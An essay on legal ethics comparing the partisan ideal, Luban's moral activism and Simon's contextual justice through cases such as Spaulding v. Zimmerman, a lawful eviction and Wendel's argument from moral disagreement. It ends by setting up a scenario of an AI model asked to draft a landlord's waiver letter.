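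Some lawyers and law students have objected to firms' work for particular clients. Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Accountability, Conscience, and Dissent in the Legal Profession* describes a controversy at the law firm Cravath over its work for the bank Credit Suisse, which became public through a leaked memo by the firm's junior lawyers. It also describes a law-student campaign against firms that represent fossil fuel companies. Junior lawyers and students can embarrass a firm, but they usually don't choose its clients.

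### When there is no other lawyer, and when there always is

If lawyers may refuse lawful work on moral grounds, some people may find nobody to represent them. *The Role of Attorney Conscience* defends moral neutrality, arguing that it gives unpopular people equal access to justice and prevents an "oligarchy of lawyers". That phrase comes from the legal scholar Stephen Pepper and reflects the fear that if all lawyers refused to help with the same lawful aim, they would in effect outlaw it without a vote.

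Luban answered that no such oligarchy exists. Ellmann agrees that lawyers hold a wide range of views, rarely coordinate, and could already refuse almost any case, but he adds that where lawyers do share a prejudice, their separate refusals add up. In Katherine Kruse's example, a lesbian couple asks for help with an adoption from a lawyer who vehemently disapproves of same-sex parenting. In a large city they can find another lawyer nearby, but if she is the only lawyer in a small town, she may decide by her own conscience whether they become parents.

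Luban admits that Kruse's example is a problem for such a lawyer, but suspects that such cases are rare. More often, he thinks, lawyer and client share values and the client just doesn't want scruples to get in the way of winning. He may be right, but that doesn't help the couple. A better reply for moral activism is that leaving someone without any access to the law is itself a harm, so a lawyer who knows she is the last one available has a moral reason to take a case she could otherwise refuse. That reason would not oblige her to help prosecute an innocent man, but it could well outweigh her disapproval of a lawful adoption.

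No professional rule requires her to see it that way. Wendel, in *Lawyers as Quasi-Public Actors*, notes that the American Bar Association's rules include a duty to provide free services to those who need them, but that nobody can enforce it through professional discipline. Luban's proposal for compulsory unpaid work would make more lawyers available to poor clients, but it would not by itself find a willing lawyer for a client whom everyone dislikes.

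Most paying clients, by contrast, can hire someone else if a lawyer refuses. Refusal can then look like an easy way for the lawyer to feel virtuous while another lawyer does the same harm to the third party. Refusing can be hard, because the lawyer may lose a valuable client and large firms now face more competition and less loyalty from their clients, but it may well do nothing to prevent the harm.

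Luban's reply draws on Aristophanes' play *Lysistrata*, in which wives refuse to sleep with their husbands until the men stop making war. He argues that much of morality works through informal pressure from spouses, friends and colleagues, and that a lawyer's refusal to cooperate is part of it. One refusal may only delay a client, but several can make a scheme slow and expensive. But the wives succeed because they all refuse together, which lawyers rarely do. If lawyers did, Luban could answer the charge that refusing is useless, but he would have more trouble answering the charge of oligarchy.

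A lawyer's refusal therefore has the most force against clients who can't go elsewhere, who are often poor. Edmundson observes that lawyers already seem to take more control over clients who can pay less. Ellmann says it would be particularly distressing if the only clients who got vigorous moral advice were those who couldn't afford to escape it. Luban's exception for weak clients covers a tenant facing a large landlord, but not one poor person suing another.

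Wendel reports that Monroe Freedman, a leading defender of zealous advocacy, accepted that a lawyer can be morally accountable for taking on an immoral cause, but denied that moral standards outside the law should limit her zeal once she has taken the case. This would protect a poor client from a lawyer who takes the case and then holds back, but it wouldn't help the couple in the small town, whose lawyer could still turn them away.

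## Contextual justice and the merits of the case

When a moral activist turns a client away, the client can fairly ask why the lawyer's morals should decide who gets legal help. Simon's lawyers also refuse some clients and tactics, but they base those refusals on the law. Luban's *Reason and passion in legal ethics* quotes Simon's basic maxim that lawyers should do whatever, "considering the relevant circumstances of the particular case", seems "likely to promote justice".

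Simon uses "justice" to mean legal merit, which he ties to the basic values of the legal system. A lawyer who asks what justice requires is therefore making a legal judgment, based on the same statutes, precedents and principles she would use to advise a client, not on her private morality. On this view, a lawyer's belief that gambling is sinful gives her no reason to refuse a casino's sound contract claim. She may also have to refuse a scheme that defeats the purpose of a tax law, even if she sees nothing wrong with tax avoidance.

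In a lecture recorded in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (Simon, Taylor and colleagues, 2000), Simon distinguished a client's rights from a client's interests. He asked his audience to imagine that an old school acquaintance, Clyde Barrow, wants them to drive the getaway car for a bank robbery. Clyde answers every refusal with an argument lawyers use to defend partisanship, such as "Who are you to impose your values on me?" He also argues that the statute doesn't cover his plan, because it forbids taking a bank's money by force or fraud and he will use a toy gun without claiming that it is real. The state's supreme court has upheld the conviction of a robber who used a toy gun, but Clyde says that case is different because the gun was a toy semiautomatic and his is a toy handgun.

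Simon distinguished lawyers from a getaway driver, who also helps someone in need against a rich institution and the state. Lawyers protect rights, he said, and rights leave other people a fair measure of freedom too. In his view, a lawyer owes loyalty to the client's rights, which may not include everything the client wants. Rhode's *In Pursuit of Justice* quotes Simon's similar answer to the argument that partisanship respects clients' autonomy. He saw no basis for preferring clients' autonomy to that of the people they are in conflict with. Because justice is central to his theory, Simon places himself with Luban and against Wendel.

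### Why Simon rejects categorical rules

Simon mainly criticizes categorical rules, which fix a lawyer's response once a few listed facts are present and forbid her to weigh anything else. Under a categorical rule of confidentiality, a lawyer who learns a secret from a client must keep it unless a listed exception applies, however much harm her silence causes. Levine reports in *Taking Ethical Discretion Seriously* that Simon was surprised this formalism survived in legal ethics after lawyers had abandoned it in nearly every other field.

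In the lecture, Simon said that the law mostly keeps rigid rules for people nobody trusts, such as police officers who must warn suspects of their rights, and for issues nobody much cares about. Elsewhere it uses standards such as reasonableness and due process. Lawyers already work under such a standard. If a client sues for malpractice, the lawyer can't avoid liability just by showing that no rule prohibited what she did, because the court asks whether she took proper care in the circumstances. Simon saw no reason why lawyers should use complex judgment for their clients and a much simpler kind for everyone else.

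He would replace most rigid rules with rebuttable presumptions and illustrative cases. A lawyer follows a rebuttable presumption unless she finds that the circumstances make it inappropriate, and she follows an illustrative case if her own case is similar in the ways that matter. On confidentiality, he would presume that lawyers should keep a client's secrets except to the extent that disclosure is necessary to prevent substantial injustice.

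Judges and prosecutors already reason like this. One American code directs prosecutors "to seek justice, not merely to convict", and Simon said this phrase partly inspired his maxim. He was comparing their style of judgment, and did not mean that a defence lawyer should make the same decisions as a prosecutor. Gordon explains in *The radical conservatism of The Practice of Justice* that Simon's lawyers should think like judges about what the law is, but need not behave like judges when capable judges are available.

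Levine cites the legal scholar Fred Zacharias, who concluded that the duty to seek justice had not worked for prosecutors, and that such a vague standard might even make them reflect less. Levine thinks Simon avoids this problem because he spends a whole chapter applying his idea to concrete situations.

### How the method works

A lawyer using this method first compares the merits of a client's claims with those of opponents and other potential clients, as Simon proposed in 1988. Under the partisan ideal, she would consider only whether a claim is too weak to be arguable. The comparison makes sense because a lawyer's time is limited, and a month spent on a weak appeal can't go to someone with a better claim. She keeps making this judgment after accepting a client, so she might bring the client's good claim and leave out a bad one that would only raise the other side's costs.

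Within a case, the lawyer then has to settle three tensions.

**Substance versus procedure.** A lawyer can work for the right result directly or trust the procedure to produce it. The less reliable the procedure, the more responsibility she has for the outcome. In a lecture published with colleagues, Simon said that lawyers can often rely on the process if they have reason to think it is generally fair and that their own conduct isn't making it less so. He also regarded some procedures as rights regardless of the results they produce.

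In Simon's example, a truthful witness with poor eyesight correctly places the accused at the scene of a crime, and the accused has told her lawyer that she was there. Cross-examining the witness about his eyesight to suggest a mistaken identification would make the jury less likely to find the truth, so Simon would usually forbid it. But if the accused is innocent and misleading circumstantial evidence points to her, the same cross-examination might help the jury reach the right verdict. Simon allows it only as an exceptional response, because a lawyer who thought such cases were routine would no longer accept the adversary system's premise that juries are best placed to find the facts.

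A lawyer can follow a rule's wording or its purpose. According to West, Simon wants lawyers to give up arguments that are arguably true to the letter of a law but clearly frustrate its meaning. But Simon doesn't always prefer purpose. If a painted kerb means that drivers may park for twenty minutes, a driver has a right to twenty minutes and needn't ask what the rule is for. According to Gordon, Simon also points out that lawyers sometimes treat a rule as a dead letter because it has lost its force.

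A lawyer also has to decide how much of the surrounding situation belongs to the issue. A narrow frame includes the claim, the rule and the parties' conduct in one transaction, while a broad one may include their history, their resources and the wider effects of the law. Simon illustrates the difference with the trial of Queen Caroline in 1820. Her lawyer, Lord Brougham, defended her against the King's charge of adultery and threatened to reveal that the King had secretly married someone else before her. Partisan lawyers like to quote Brougham's statement that an advocate knows only his client.

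Simon thought Brougham had much better reasons than that. Brougham believed Queen Caroline was innocent, and if the King already had a wife, his marriage to Caroline was invalid and she could not legally have committed adultery. Those reasons fit a narrow framing of the case. Brougham also thought the prosecution was improper because the King had treated her badly and been repeatedly unfaithful, but that reason matters only in a broader framing.

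Simon applies the whole method to criminal defence, where Luban makes an exception. In a narrow frame, harsh cross-examination of a truthful witness merely helps a guilty client. But Gordon reports that Simon is willing to consider a broader frame, in which American penalties for minor offences are so savage that defence lawyers may use almost any tactic to bargain them down.

### A benefits claim, step by step

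In *The Practice of Justice*, Simon compares a poor benefits claimant with a rich taxpayer, each of whom could gain by exploiting the rules. Suppose, in a similar case, that a woman and her children live rent-free in her cousin's house. The benefit rules count free lodging as income and reduce her payment. If she paid her cousin a few dollars a month, the lodging would no longer be free, and on a literal reading of the rules she would get the full payment. Her lawyer has to decide whether to suggest this to her.

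The lawyer has good reason to spend time on the claimant's case, because she needs the money for basic living costs and probably can't pay anyone else to help her. But her need doesn't settle whether the claim has legal merit.

Suppose first that the procedure is reliable. A competent official will see what the client pays and who owns the house, the agency has its own lawyers, and a tribunal can correct mistakes. The lawyer can then present the arrangement openly and argue that it satisfies the rule, even if she isn't sure the argument is right, because someone with authority and the relevant facts will decide.

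The rule's immediate purpose counts against the claimant. It presumably exists so that the state doesn't pay for housing costs people don't have, and a token rent hardly changes her costs. The rule's wording favours her, and so does the larger purpose of the benefits scheme, which is to give people enough to live on. Simon wrote that a lawyer might treat the claimant's interest in a minimally adequate income as a value of exceptional legal importance. The rent still looks like a trick if the lawyer frames the issue narrowly, but a broader frame includes whether the reduced payment is enough to feed the children. That makes the claimant's case stronger, so Simon's lawyer could help her.

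Now suppose that the official is overworked and approves every form without reading it. Nobody will examine the token rent, so the lawyer's advice effectively decides whether the claimant gets the money, and she must judge for herself whether the law supports the payment. If she thinks it does, she can still help. If she has only a doubtful argument, she should not use it here, even though she could properly have put it to a competent tribunal. If the overworked official instead rejected nearly every claim unread, the same rule might justify more forceful tactics for a claimant who deserved to win.

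In the lecture, Simon also said that a lawyer may need a more moderate style when the other side is inadequately represented, since the adversary system assumes two competent sides. Suppose the cousin later sues the claimant for a proper rent and has no lawyer. A standard adversarial defence might defeat a good claim merely because the cousin doesn't know which documents to produce. The claimant's lawyer could still contest the amount, but she probably shouldn't rely on a missing document to win.

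By the same reasoning, the defence lawyers in Spaulding v. Zimmerman could not leave the result to the process, because they knew neither the opposing lawyer nor the judge had heard of the aneurysm. The parties and the court should have considered whether the crash had caused it, but the lawyers' silence prevented them from doing so.

On Simon's view, a lawyer should refuse to help the rich taxpayer with the scheme. Bruce Ledewitz, a law professor on the panel that replied to the lecture, thought the distinction between the taxpayer and the claimant had no basis in law. He argued that the law supports paying as little tax as possible just as much as it supports a fair income for the poor. He said the claimant's interest was morally rather than legally compelling, and that Simon had put a commitment he already held into legal language.

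Simon's distinction has some legal basis, because a benefits scheme exists to support people like the claimant, while tax laws don't generally exist to help rich people avoid tax. But the argument depends on looking beyond the rule about free lodging to the scheme as a whole, and the legislature may already have considered that larger purpose when it set the reduction. The law doesn't specify how broadly the lawyer should look, and Ledewitz could fairly say that the lawyer's sympathies are likely to decide it.

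### When the profession's rules forbid the just result

Simon's hardest case is the Innocent Convict, modelled on the case of Leo Frank. A client tells his lawyer that he committed a murder for which another man faces execution. As Levine explains, Simon applies the reliability rule and finds that the lawyer has some responsibility to assess the merits, because the procedure has failed the convicted man and is unlikely to correct itself. Simon concludes that she should reveal what she knows, because she can see that the execution would be a terrible injustice.

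When Simon wrote, the American Bar Association's model rules did not allow this disclosure. He suggested interpreting them to permit it if possible, and otherwise defying them. He described defiance as a commitment to legal values more fundamental than those behind the rule. Robert Cochran, another legal scholar, agreed that the lawyer should disclose the information but thought her reason was moral, and noted that Simon cited no legal source for disclosure. The association has since changed its model rule to let lawyers reveal information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. In states that have adopted the change, the conflict in this case no longer arises, although the rule only permits the disclosure that Simon would require.

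Maura Strassberg, whom Levine also discusses, tried to reach a similar result without defying the older confidentiality rules, by reading them in light of their principles. She argued that the defence lawyers in the Minnesota case had not learned of the aneurysm from their client, so revealing it would not have discouraged clients from speaking frankly. She added that Spaulding's own doctors and lawyer should have found it. Finally, she argued that a client who endangers someone and then refuses to allow disclosure for financial gain may not deserve complete loyalty. This last reason doesn't fit the case, because nobody asked John Zimmerman for permission and he never refused it.

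Defenders of strict confidentiality answer that clients will stop telling lawyers the truth if lawyers may reveal it. Simon replied in the lecture that confidentiality also means lawyers tell other people less, and that nobody had shown that the benefits outweigh this drawback. He cited a survey by Zacharias in which most lay people believed that lawyers would disclose a secret in an extreme case such as the Innocent Convict. Nearly all the lawyers surveyed said they did not try to explain confidentiality to clients. This is some evidence that people's willingness to confide in lawyers doesn't depend on knowing the exact rule. However, the lay people were not clients, and the survey can't show how clients would behave if lawyers began to reveal secrets more often.

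### Objections from Simon's allies

In 1999 the *Stanford Law Review* published a symposium on *The Practice of Justice*. Simon's rejoinder, *The legal and the ethical in legal ethics*, described the disagreements as family quarrels, because all seven commentators wanted lawyers to use more complex judgment and take more responsibility for people other than their clients.

Luban objected that legal merit is too indeterminate to guide anyone. Simon held that legal doctrine contains opposing principles, a view he had borrowed from Critical Legal Studies, a movement of left-wing legal scholars. If so, a lawyer can find legal support for any plausible moral intuition, and her moral views will decide which principle she picks. Luban concluded that Simon's theory, though presented as law-centred, was really centred on morality.

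Part of Simon's reply concerned rhetoric. He said his friends in Critical Legal Studies had stressed indeterminacy to weaken the authority of conservative judges, but that doing so in legal ethics had the opposite effect, because lawyers already dismissed moral criticism as subjective, which protected the existing rules. If critics spoke of law and justice instead, he argued, lawyers could not so easily accuse them of "playing God". He may well be right about how lawyers react, but this doesn't show that legal merit gives determinate answers. His examples of malpractice and reasonable care are a better reply to Luban, because courts apply such standards every day and nobody thinks them meaningless. But in those cases a judge or jury eventually reviews the lawyer's judgment, while nobody may ever review her private decision about a client.

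In a review titled *Apparently substantial, oddly hollow*, Feldman (1999) argued that Simon's theory lacks a source of moral authority. The partisan ideal draws its authority from libertarianism, which gives individuals a claim to pursue their own ends. Simon replaces libertarianism with justice, but Feldman thinks that justice as he defines it cannot provide that authority. She argues that his dislike of crude rules led him to overlook Kant's different point that ethical requirements are not optional and do not vary with personal interpretation.

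Simon could answer that lawyers accept the legal system's basic values when they join the profession. That gives them a reason to follow those values, but a much weaker one if the values are bad. Luban posed this difficulty as a dilemma. If every conflict between law and morality is really a conflict between legal norms, then the law, properly understood, can never be pernicious, which is hard to believe. But if some laws are unjust, then some of these conflicts remain, and lawyers need moral reasons to resolve them. Luban still thought Simon had found something important, since many apparent moral dilemmas come from reading the law too narrowly.

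West worried about what lawyers would do under a bad government if they had learned to equate law with justice. Simon conceded the danger and gave an example. In 1962 the Argentine Supreme Court came under pressure to let the military's candidate take the presidential oath. One judge objected that the constitution's text forbade it, and another replied, "He who saves the Republic cannot possibly be violating the law." Simon answered that appeals to the deeper purposes of law have also helped people resist repression, and that their effect depends on the context. He thought his approach promising for American lawyers of his own time, who distrusted moral talk but often found the ideals of their profession inspiring. He therefore defended the theory for a particular profession under a reasonably decent legal system, which is a narrower claim than his maxim suggests.

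Even under a decent system, lawyers may not know enough to judge the merits. Simon's reliability rule partly allows for this, because under it a lawyer should normally rely on the process and act on her own view only if she can reliably tell that the process has broken down. The defence lawyers in Minnesota could tell that it had, but a lawyer who merely suspects her client is lying usually can't.

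Luban doubted lawyers' reasoning as well as their information. He thought Simon's method was intellectually exhausting and required lawyers to set aside the moral feelings that would help them most. "We just aren't that smart," he wrote. Simon said a lawyer without time for a full analysis should fall back on "presumptive responses to broad categories of situations". Luban replied that Simon never said how to work out those responses. This is a serious gap, because busy lawyers would use them far more often than the full method.

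Discretion also gives lawyers room to favour themselves. A lawyer who wants to keep a rich client has a reason to find legal merit in whatever the client proposes. At the symposium, Tanina Rostain raised the problem of how the conditions of practice would bias lawyers' decisions. In the lecture, Simon addressed the related worry that lawyers who care about third parties will lose business to lawyers who don't. He replied that clients also need lawyers to persuade officials and business partners to trust them, and that a lawyer known for respecting other people's rights should be better at this. That seems plausible for a company negotiating a long partnership, but the argument applies much less to a client who wants to win one lawsuit and have no further dealings with the other side.

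Outside review would reduce the temptation. Simon wanted courts and professional bodies to develop his standards case by case, as they had developed the duty of care. He noted that federal court rules already require litigation tactics to have a proper purpose and a reasonable basis. When Rhode and others pressed him for details, he admitted that his proposals were sketchy. Margaret Krasik, another member of the Duquesne panel, objected that lawyers would still be writing and interpreting their own ethics without hearing from the public.

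### Levine on discretion and rules

Levine argues that Simon's model doesn't give individual lawyers more discretion. In the Innocent Convict case, the old rule required silence and Simon requires disclosure, so a lawyer who conscientiously disagrees is no freer than before. Levine finds Simon's argument for disclosure compelling, but thinks it presumptuous to treat disclosure as the only viable answer when the organised bar and many state courts had adopted the opposite rule.

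Levine's alternative is a duty to deliberate. A lawyer facing a complex ethical question would have to consider the relevant issues and reach her decision in a way she could justify, but the profession would not dictate the decision. Levine thinks other reformers also either prescribe an answer or let lawyers act without showing that they have thought about the question.

Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "discretion". Simon compares lawyers with judges, who can decide wrongly even when they have discretion, for example over whether to admit a piece of evidence. Discretion in this sense means weighing all the relevant circumstances, which in an extreme case may all favour one answer. Levine is right, though, that this gives little freedom to a lawyer whose conscience disagrees.

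Levine's proposal would improve on a rule that merely permits disclosure, because lawyers would have to think before keeping silent. But the third party would still depend on what the lawyer decides. The defence lawyers in Minnesota could have deliberated carefully, written down respectable reasons for protecting their client's confidence, and still let David Spaulding go home without knowing about his aneurysm.

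## Where the two models part, and by what authority advocates judge

Luban and Simon agree more than their published exchanges suggest. Luban considers Simon a kindred spirit, and quotes Simon as saying that he has tended in public to focus on "the relatively few matters on which we disagree". They disagree mainly over whether a lawyer's standard comes from ordinary morality or from the law, and most of their other differences follow from that.

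| | Partisan ideal | Moral activism | Contextual justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The client's lawful aims | Ordinary morality | Legal merit |
| Reason to depart from the client's wishes | A law or professional rule forbids the act | The act is wrong enough to outweigh professional duty | The law doesn't support the aim or tactic, and the procedure is unlikely to correct the problem |
| Usual response | Carry on within the rules | Argue, then limit help, refuse or leave | Run the case differently, for example by dropping a weak claim or going easier on an opponent without a lawyer |
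| What the lawyer must know | What the client wants and what the rules allow | Who will suffer, how badly, and whether anything justifies it | The facts, the law and its purposes, and how reliable the procedure is |
| Who can review the judgment | Courts and disciplinary bodies, for broken rules | Nobody reviews the moral judgment itself | Courts and professional bodies, under standards Simon only sketched |

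Simon and Luban differ on whether anyone should review a lawyer's judgment. In *Authoritarian Legal Ethics*, a 2012 review of a book by Wendel, Simon wrote that lawyers should act on notions of justice they can defend "in terms of legal authority and public values". He wanted regulators to hold lawyers accountable for unreasonable judgments about third parties. Luban leaves the judgment to the lawyer and proposes no comparable reviewer. A disciplinary body could punish a moral activist for breaking a rule, but it would not be checking her moral reasoning.

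### Three verdicts on Spaulding v. Zimmerman

Under the partisan ideal, the defence lawyers were right to use the other side's mistake but should have asked John Zimmerman what he wanted.

By Luban's standard, a lawyer would also have talked to Zimmerman first, but she would have told him that Spaulding, his co-worker, might die and tried to persuade him to agree to a warning. If Zimmerman had refused or the insurers had objected, she should have warned Spaulding anyway, because her silence would have put an innocent man's life at risk.

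Simon's standard focuses on the settlement. A lawyer applying contextual justice should have made sure that the judge and Spaulding's lawyer knew about the aneurysm before the judge approved the settlement, and should then have argued openly about whether the crash had caused it.

Under both models, then, the silence was wrong, but small changes to the facts would lead them to different answers. Suppose Hannah had been certain that Spaulding was born with the aneurysm. Spaulding's claim over the crash would have been worth no more than his lawyer thought, so a defense lawyer concerned with the merits of that claim would have had little to correct. A moral activist would still have warned him. Simon could reply that the law also values life, but that argument goes well beyond the merits of the case before the court.

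If Hannah had instead found lung damage that no doctor could treat but that doubled the value of the claim, a warning would not have saved Spaulding's life. A moral activist would have had only his lost money to weigh against her client's confidentiality. Simon's lawyer would have had almost as strong a reason as before to stop the judge from approving too low a settlement. The real case involved both a danger to life and an undervalued claim, so the two critics of the partisan ideal seem to agree more than they do.

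### A lawful but cruel eviction

The two models differ more visibly when the law clearly supports something cruel. For example, a landlord might want to evict a terminally ill tenant because she is two months behind with the rent. He has other empty flats and doesn't need the money. The statute entitles him to evict her, and the legislature voted down an exception for serious illness. The tenant has a good lawyer, and the judge will hear about her illness.

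A lawyer who follows Simon has little reason to turn the landlord away. The law supports his claim, the procedure is reliable, and the legislature's vote makes it hard to argue that some deeper purpose of the statute protects the tenant. The lawyer might ask him to wait, or decide that another client should come first. But if she takes the case and he insists on going ahead, she can pursue the eviction.

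A moral activist would press the landlord much harder to wait. If he refused, she would probably decline the case, because making a dying woman homeless is a serious harm and he would gain almost nothing from it. If she were already representing him, she would need a stronger reason to withdraw.

The case is awkward for both Simon and Luban. A lawyer who follows Simon helps with something cruel and justifies it by pointing to the legal system, much as a partisan would. Against Luban, the landlord can appeal to his own freedom of choice, and he can also ask what entitles a lawyer to withhold help with a remedy that elected representatives decided to give him.

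### The objection from moral disagreement

Wendel developed that question into a general argument in *Lawyers and Fidelity to Law* (2010). The New Zealand philosopher Tim Dare had made a similar argument a year earlier in *The Counsel of Rogues?* As Luban and Wendel describe it in their joint history of the field, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasonable citizens disagree about justice and about what makes a good life, and more reasoning will not bring them to agree.
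2. They still need common decisions on many of the matters they disagree about.
3. Legal institutions provide those decisions, and citizens should abide by them even when they dislike a particular result.
4. Lawyers who refuse or limit lawful help because of their own moral views put those views in place of the common decision.
5. Lawyers should therefore not normally judge their clients' lawful aims, or the lawful means of pursuing them.

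In one of their examples, product safety, people reasonably disagree about how far a manufacturer should be responsible for injuries to its customers. But manufacturers and customers both need to know what the rule is, and without a settled one there would be fewer useful products. Simon reports that Wendel also compares the legal system to arbitration. Someone who agrees to arbitration and then rejects the award because he thinks it is wrong has missed the point of having an arbitrator.

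The conclusion depends on what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz calls an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. On this argument, the law already settles whether the landlord may evict, so his lawyer should normally leave the cruelty of the eviction out of her deliberations, even if she is right that it is cruel. *The Role of Attorney Conscience* reports Pepper's related point that legislatures, courts and agencies are accountable to the public in ways that a private lawyer is not.

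Wendel thinks the law governing lawyers creates strong presumptions that a lawyer can sometimes override, and he accepts that she may refuse a client on moral grounds if she does so rarely. He holds that lawyers owe fidelity to the law rather than to their clients' goals, so he is not defending the partisan ideal. On his view, a lawyer giving advice must say what the law requires even if the client hoped for a different answer.

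Luban, Wendel and Simon have all commented on the case of Daniel Bibb, a Manhattan prosecutor. After a two-year investigation, Bibb believed that the defendants in one of his cases were innocent, but his superiors told him to go ahead. He said he "threw" the case. He shared strategic information with the defence and did not try to discredit witnesses he thought were telling the truth. Luban praised him. Wendel objected that the public had given the decision to Bibb's superiors, who had presumably considered the evidence. Simon agreed that Bibb owed them some deference, but only if they had decided in good faith, which Wendel assumed and Bibb denied. Simon seems right that an institution's decision deserves less respect if the people in charge didn't really make one. But Bibb was the main witness against his superiors, and he was also the one judging whether he was justified in disobeying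 them.

### Luban's reply

Luban answered the argument from disagreement in 2008, when Wendel and Spaulding used it against him, four years before he reviewed Wendel's book in "Misplaced Fidelity" (2012). He first argued that they exaggerate how deeply people disagree. Litigants often fight because they value the same thing, such as control of a company or custody of a child, just as Francis I of France and his rival Charles V both wanted Milan. Luban also argued that people have very different ideals of a good life but nearly all agree about the great evils, such as pain, homelessness and the loss of life or family.

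He is right about the great evils, and hardly any moral outlook would count David Spaulding's death as a good result. But people can agree that something is terrible and still disagree about who has to prevent it. The landlord may think that homelessness is dreadful but that housing his tenant is somebody else's job.

In his second reply, on humility, Luban accepts that the lawyer may be wrong but points out that the client may be wrong too. If the lawyer sets her own beliefs aside, she will have to act on someone else's, usually the client's, and Luban thinks it perverse for her to act on reasons she finds less convincing.

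Wendel can answer that the lawyer would be acting on the law, which belongs to neither of them. That is only partly true in the eviction case, because the statute lets the landlord evict but doesn't require it. His lawyer would be carrying out his choice as well as the legislature's. Luban and Wendel also count the rules that govern lawyers as part of what society has settled, and those rules let a lawyer decline a case, so a lawyer who turns the landlord away is using a freedom the law gives her. The fourth premise therefore seems too strong as an objection to refusing clients. It is much more convincing against a lawyer who breaks a rule, for example by revealing a secret she is legally required to keep.

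Wendel and Alice Woolley also object that moral activists expect too much of lawyers psychologically. The joint history compares a morally activist lawyer to a doctor trying to practise emergency medicine in constant anguish for her patients. Luban can answer this objection, because his presumption in favour of professional duties means that lawyers don't have to re-examine every case.

### Simon's reply

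Simon agrees with Wendel that the hardest problems in legal ethics come from competing legal values and that fidelity to law is the right ideal for lawyers, but he disagrees about what fidelity involves. Following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, he distinguishes rules, which either apply or don't, from principles, which count in favour of a decision without dictating it. Law contains both. The defence of necessity, for instance, sometimes excuses a person who breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm. So in Simon's view, a lawyer who weighs legal principles is applying what society has settled.

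He tests this on an extreme case set in the 1970s, when about a dozen states still had laws against sex between unmarried adults. In one county the prosecutor occasionally charges pregnant women under such a law, all of them women of colour who had sought public healthcare. A client admits to her lawyer that she broke the law, and her constitutional defences have almost no chance in the local court. But if she and the child's father falsely testify that they were in another state whenever they had sex, she will almost certainly be acquitted.

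If only rules count, the lawyer must not present the perjury. Simon argues that the rule's authority rests on principles of democracy, fairness and equality, which this prosecution hardly serves. The lawyer must weigh those principles against others, such as privacy and non-discrimination. Simon concludes that presenting the perjury might be "most consistent with fidelity to law".

Many readers will sympathise with the client, but the example supports Luban's complaint that Simon's theory presents moral judgments as legal ones. A moral activist could say directly that a lie is better than a cruel conviction, whereas Simon has to say that the law, properly understood, may favour lying to a court.

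Wendel fears that seeing others disobey laws they think unjust will make people less willing to obey laws themselves. Simon replies that Wendel has no evidence for this. Most American drivers exceed the speed limit moderately, and traffic flows better because the police tolerate it. New York lawyers used to present perjured evidence so that couples who both wanted a divorce could get one under a statute that required proof of fault. Wendel disapproves of the practice, but Simon thinks it brought the law closer to what most people believed, and he sees no sign that it encouraged other kinds of lawbreaking.

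These examples show that social order can survive some disobedience, though not how much. Simon admits he could be wrong, and argues that lawyers should concentrate on the direct consequences of their actions because nobody knows enough about such indirect effects. That advice is sensible for one lawyer with one client, but less helpful to someone writing rules for a whole profession or designing a single system that will judge for millions of people. Simon himself distinguishes the two positions, writing that a regulator may need strict rules because it can't trust lawyers in general, but that it doesn't follow that every lawyer should distrust her own judgment.

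### Which premises hurt which model

Moral disagreement is a bigger problem for Luban than for Simon. The landlord never agreed to live by his lawyer's conscience, but he does live under the law, and Simon's lawyer at least owes him an explanation in legal terms that a court or regulator could assess. This advantage is smaller than it looks because people also disagree about the law's purposes, as in the dispute over the benefits claimant and the rich taxpayer.

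The claim that law settles these disputes is open to doubt, whichever model it is used against. Kruse (2012) argues that law can't settle the deepest moral controversies, and questions whether people in a plural society should want it to. She considers the continual unsettling and resettling of such questions part of a free and democratic society. If she is right, a lawyer who resists a settled rule may do no damage. Wendel (2021), in *Pluralism, Polarization, and the Common Good*, treats the rule of law as paramount for lawyers because American politics has become so polarised. Polarisation does make agreement about justice less likely, but Wendel also mentions widespread mistrust of government, and people who mistrust it may not accept its decisions as settling much.

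The objection that lawyers undo what the law has settled applies little to Luban's lawyer when she lawfully declines a case, but considerably when she breaks a rule. It fails against Simon in ordinary cases, because his lawyer is trying to apply the law. It applies almost fully when Simon lets principles override an explicit rule, because anyone who dislikes a rule can usually find a principle to set against it. Simon's best answer is that others can review a lawyer's legal judgment, but they can't do so in the perjury case, because the plan works only if nobody finds out.

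The Minnesota case gives Wendel's argument less support than it might seem to. A court's decision can settle a dispute only if the court knows what it is deciding, and this judge did not. But the law had also settled that lawyers owe a duty of confidentiality. Wendel's premises therefore give reasons for both disclosure and silence here, and they don't show that the lawyers were right to keep quiet.

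### The complaint about a single value

Ten years before his book, Wendel made a different criticism in *Value Pluralism in Legal Ethics*. He thought many writers on legal ethics picked one value, such as loyalty to the client or social justice, and tried to rank everything else by it. He called this "evaluative monism" and cited Simon's book for the argument that a client is entitled only to as much loyalty as social justice allows.

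Wendel claimed that lawyers serve several basic values, including liberty, mercy and social stability, and that sometimes no common scale can rank them. This conflict arises within a lawyer's own deliberations, so it would remain even if she and her client agreed about everything. His examples were John W. Davis, who defended private property and established institutions, and Clarence Darrow, a radical who thought government and corporations were thoroughly corrupt. Wendel thought both were models of a good lawyer and neither represented the profession's one true tradition. A lawyer choosing between such traditions can look to the commitments she has already made in her life, so the right choice for her might be wrong for a colleague.

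The complaint is partly fair to Simon. Legal merit is a broad idea, and his method weighs many different values under it. But he expects the weighing to show which action is most likely to promote justice, and if two legal values can't be compared, there may be no answer.

It is harder to apply to Luban, who denied in 2008 that human dignity had become his new "master value". He treats justice as impersonal and respect for dignity as owed to a particular person, and he doesn't think the two compete. He also doubts that any theory can capture all of morality, because people need rules against stealing, then rules for dealing with thieves, then rules for dealing with those who punish thieves badly, and so on without end.

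Wendel's later position is open to the same complaint. In 2000 he listed "fidelity to a set of legal norms" among the single values that he thought other writers had wrongly put first. By 2010 he argued that fidelity to law is the fundamental value lawyers must serve. He could say that this leaves legislatures and courts to balance the conflicting values. But a lawyer who has to decide how to read an unclear rule, or whether a case is exceptional enough to refuse, still has to balance some of them herself.

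## What each model would require of an AI assistant

Suppose a landlord asks an AI assistant to write to his tenant, whose lease runs out in six weeks. The law in their city lets her stay for another year at the same rent unless she gives up that right in writing. A new tenant would pay more, so he wants a friendly but firm letter offering her £300 if she signs a waiver by Friday. The waiver mentions the right in general terms, which is all the law requires. He doesn't say whether she knows she has this right.

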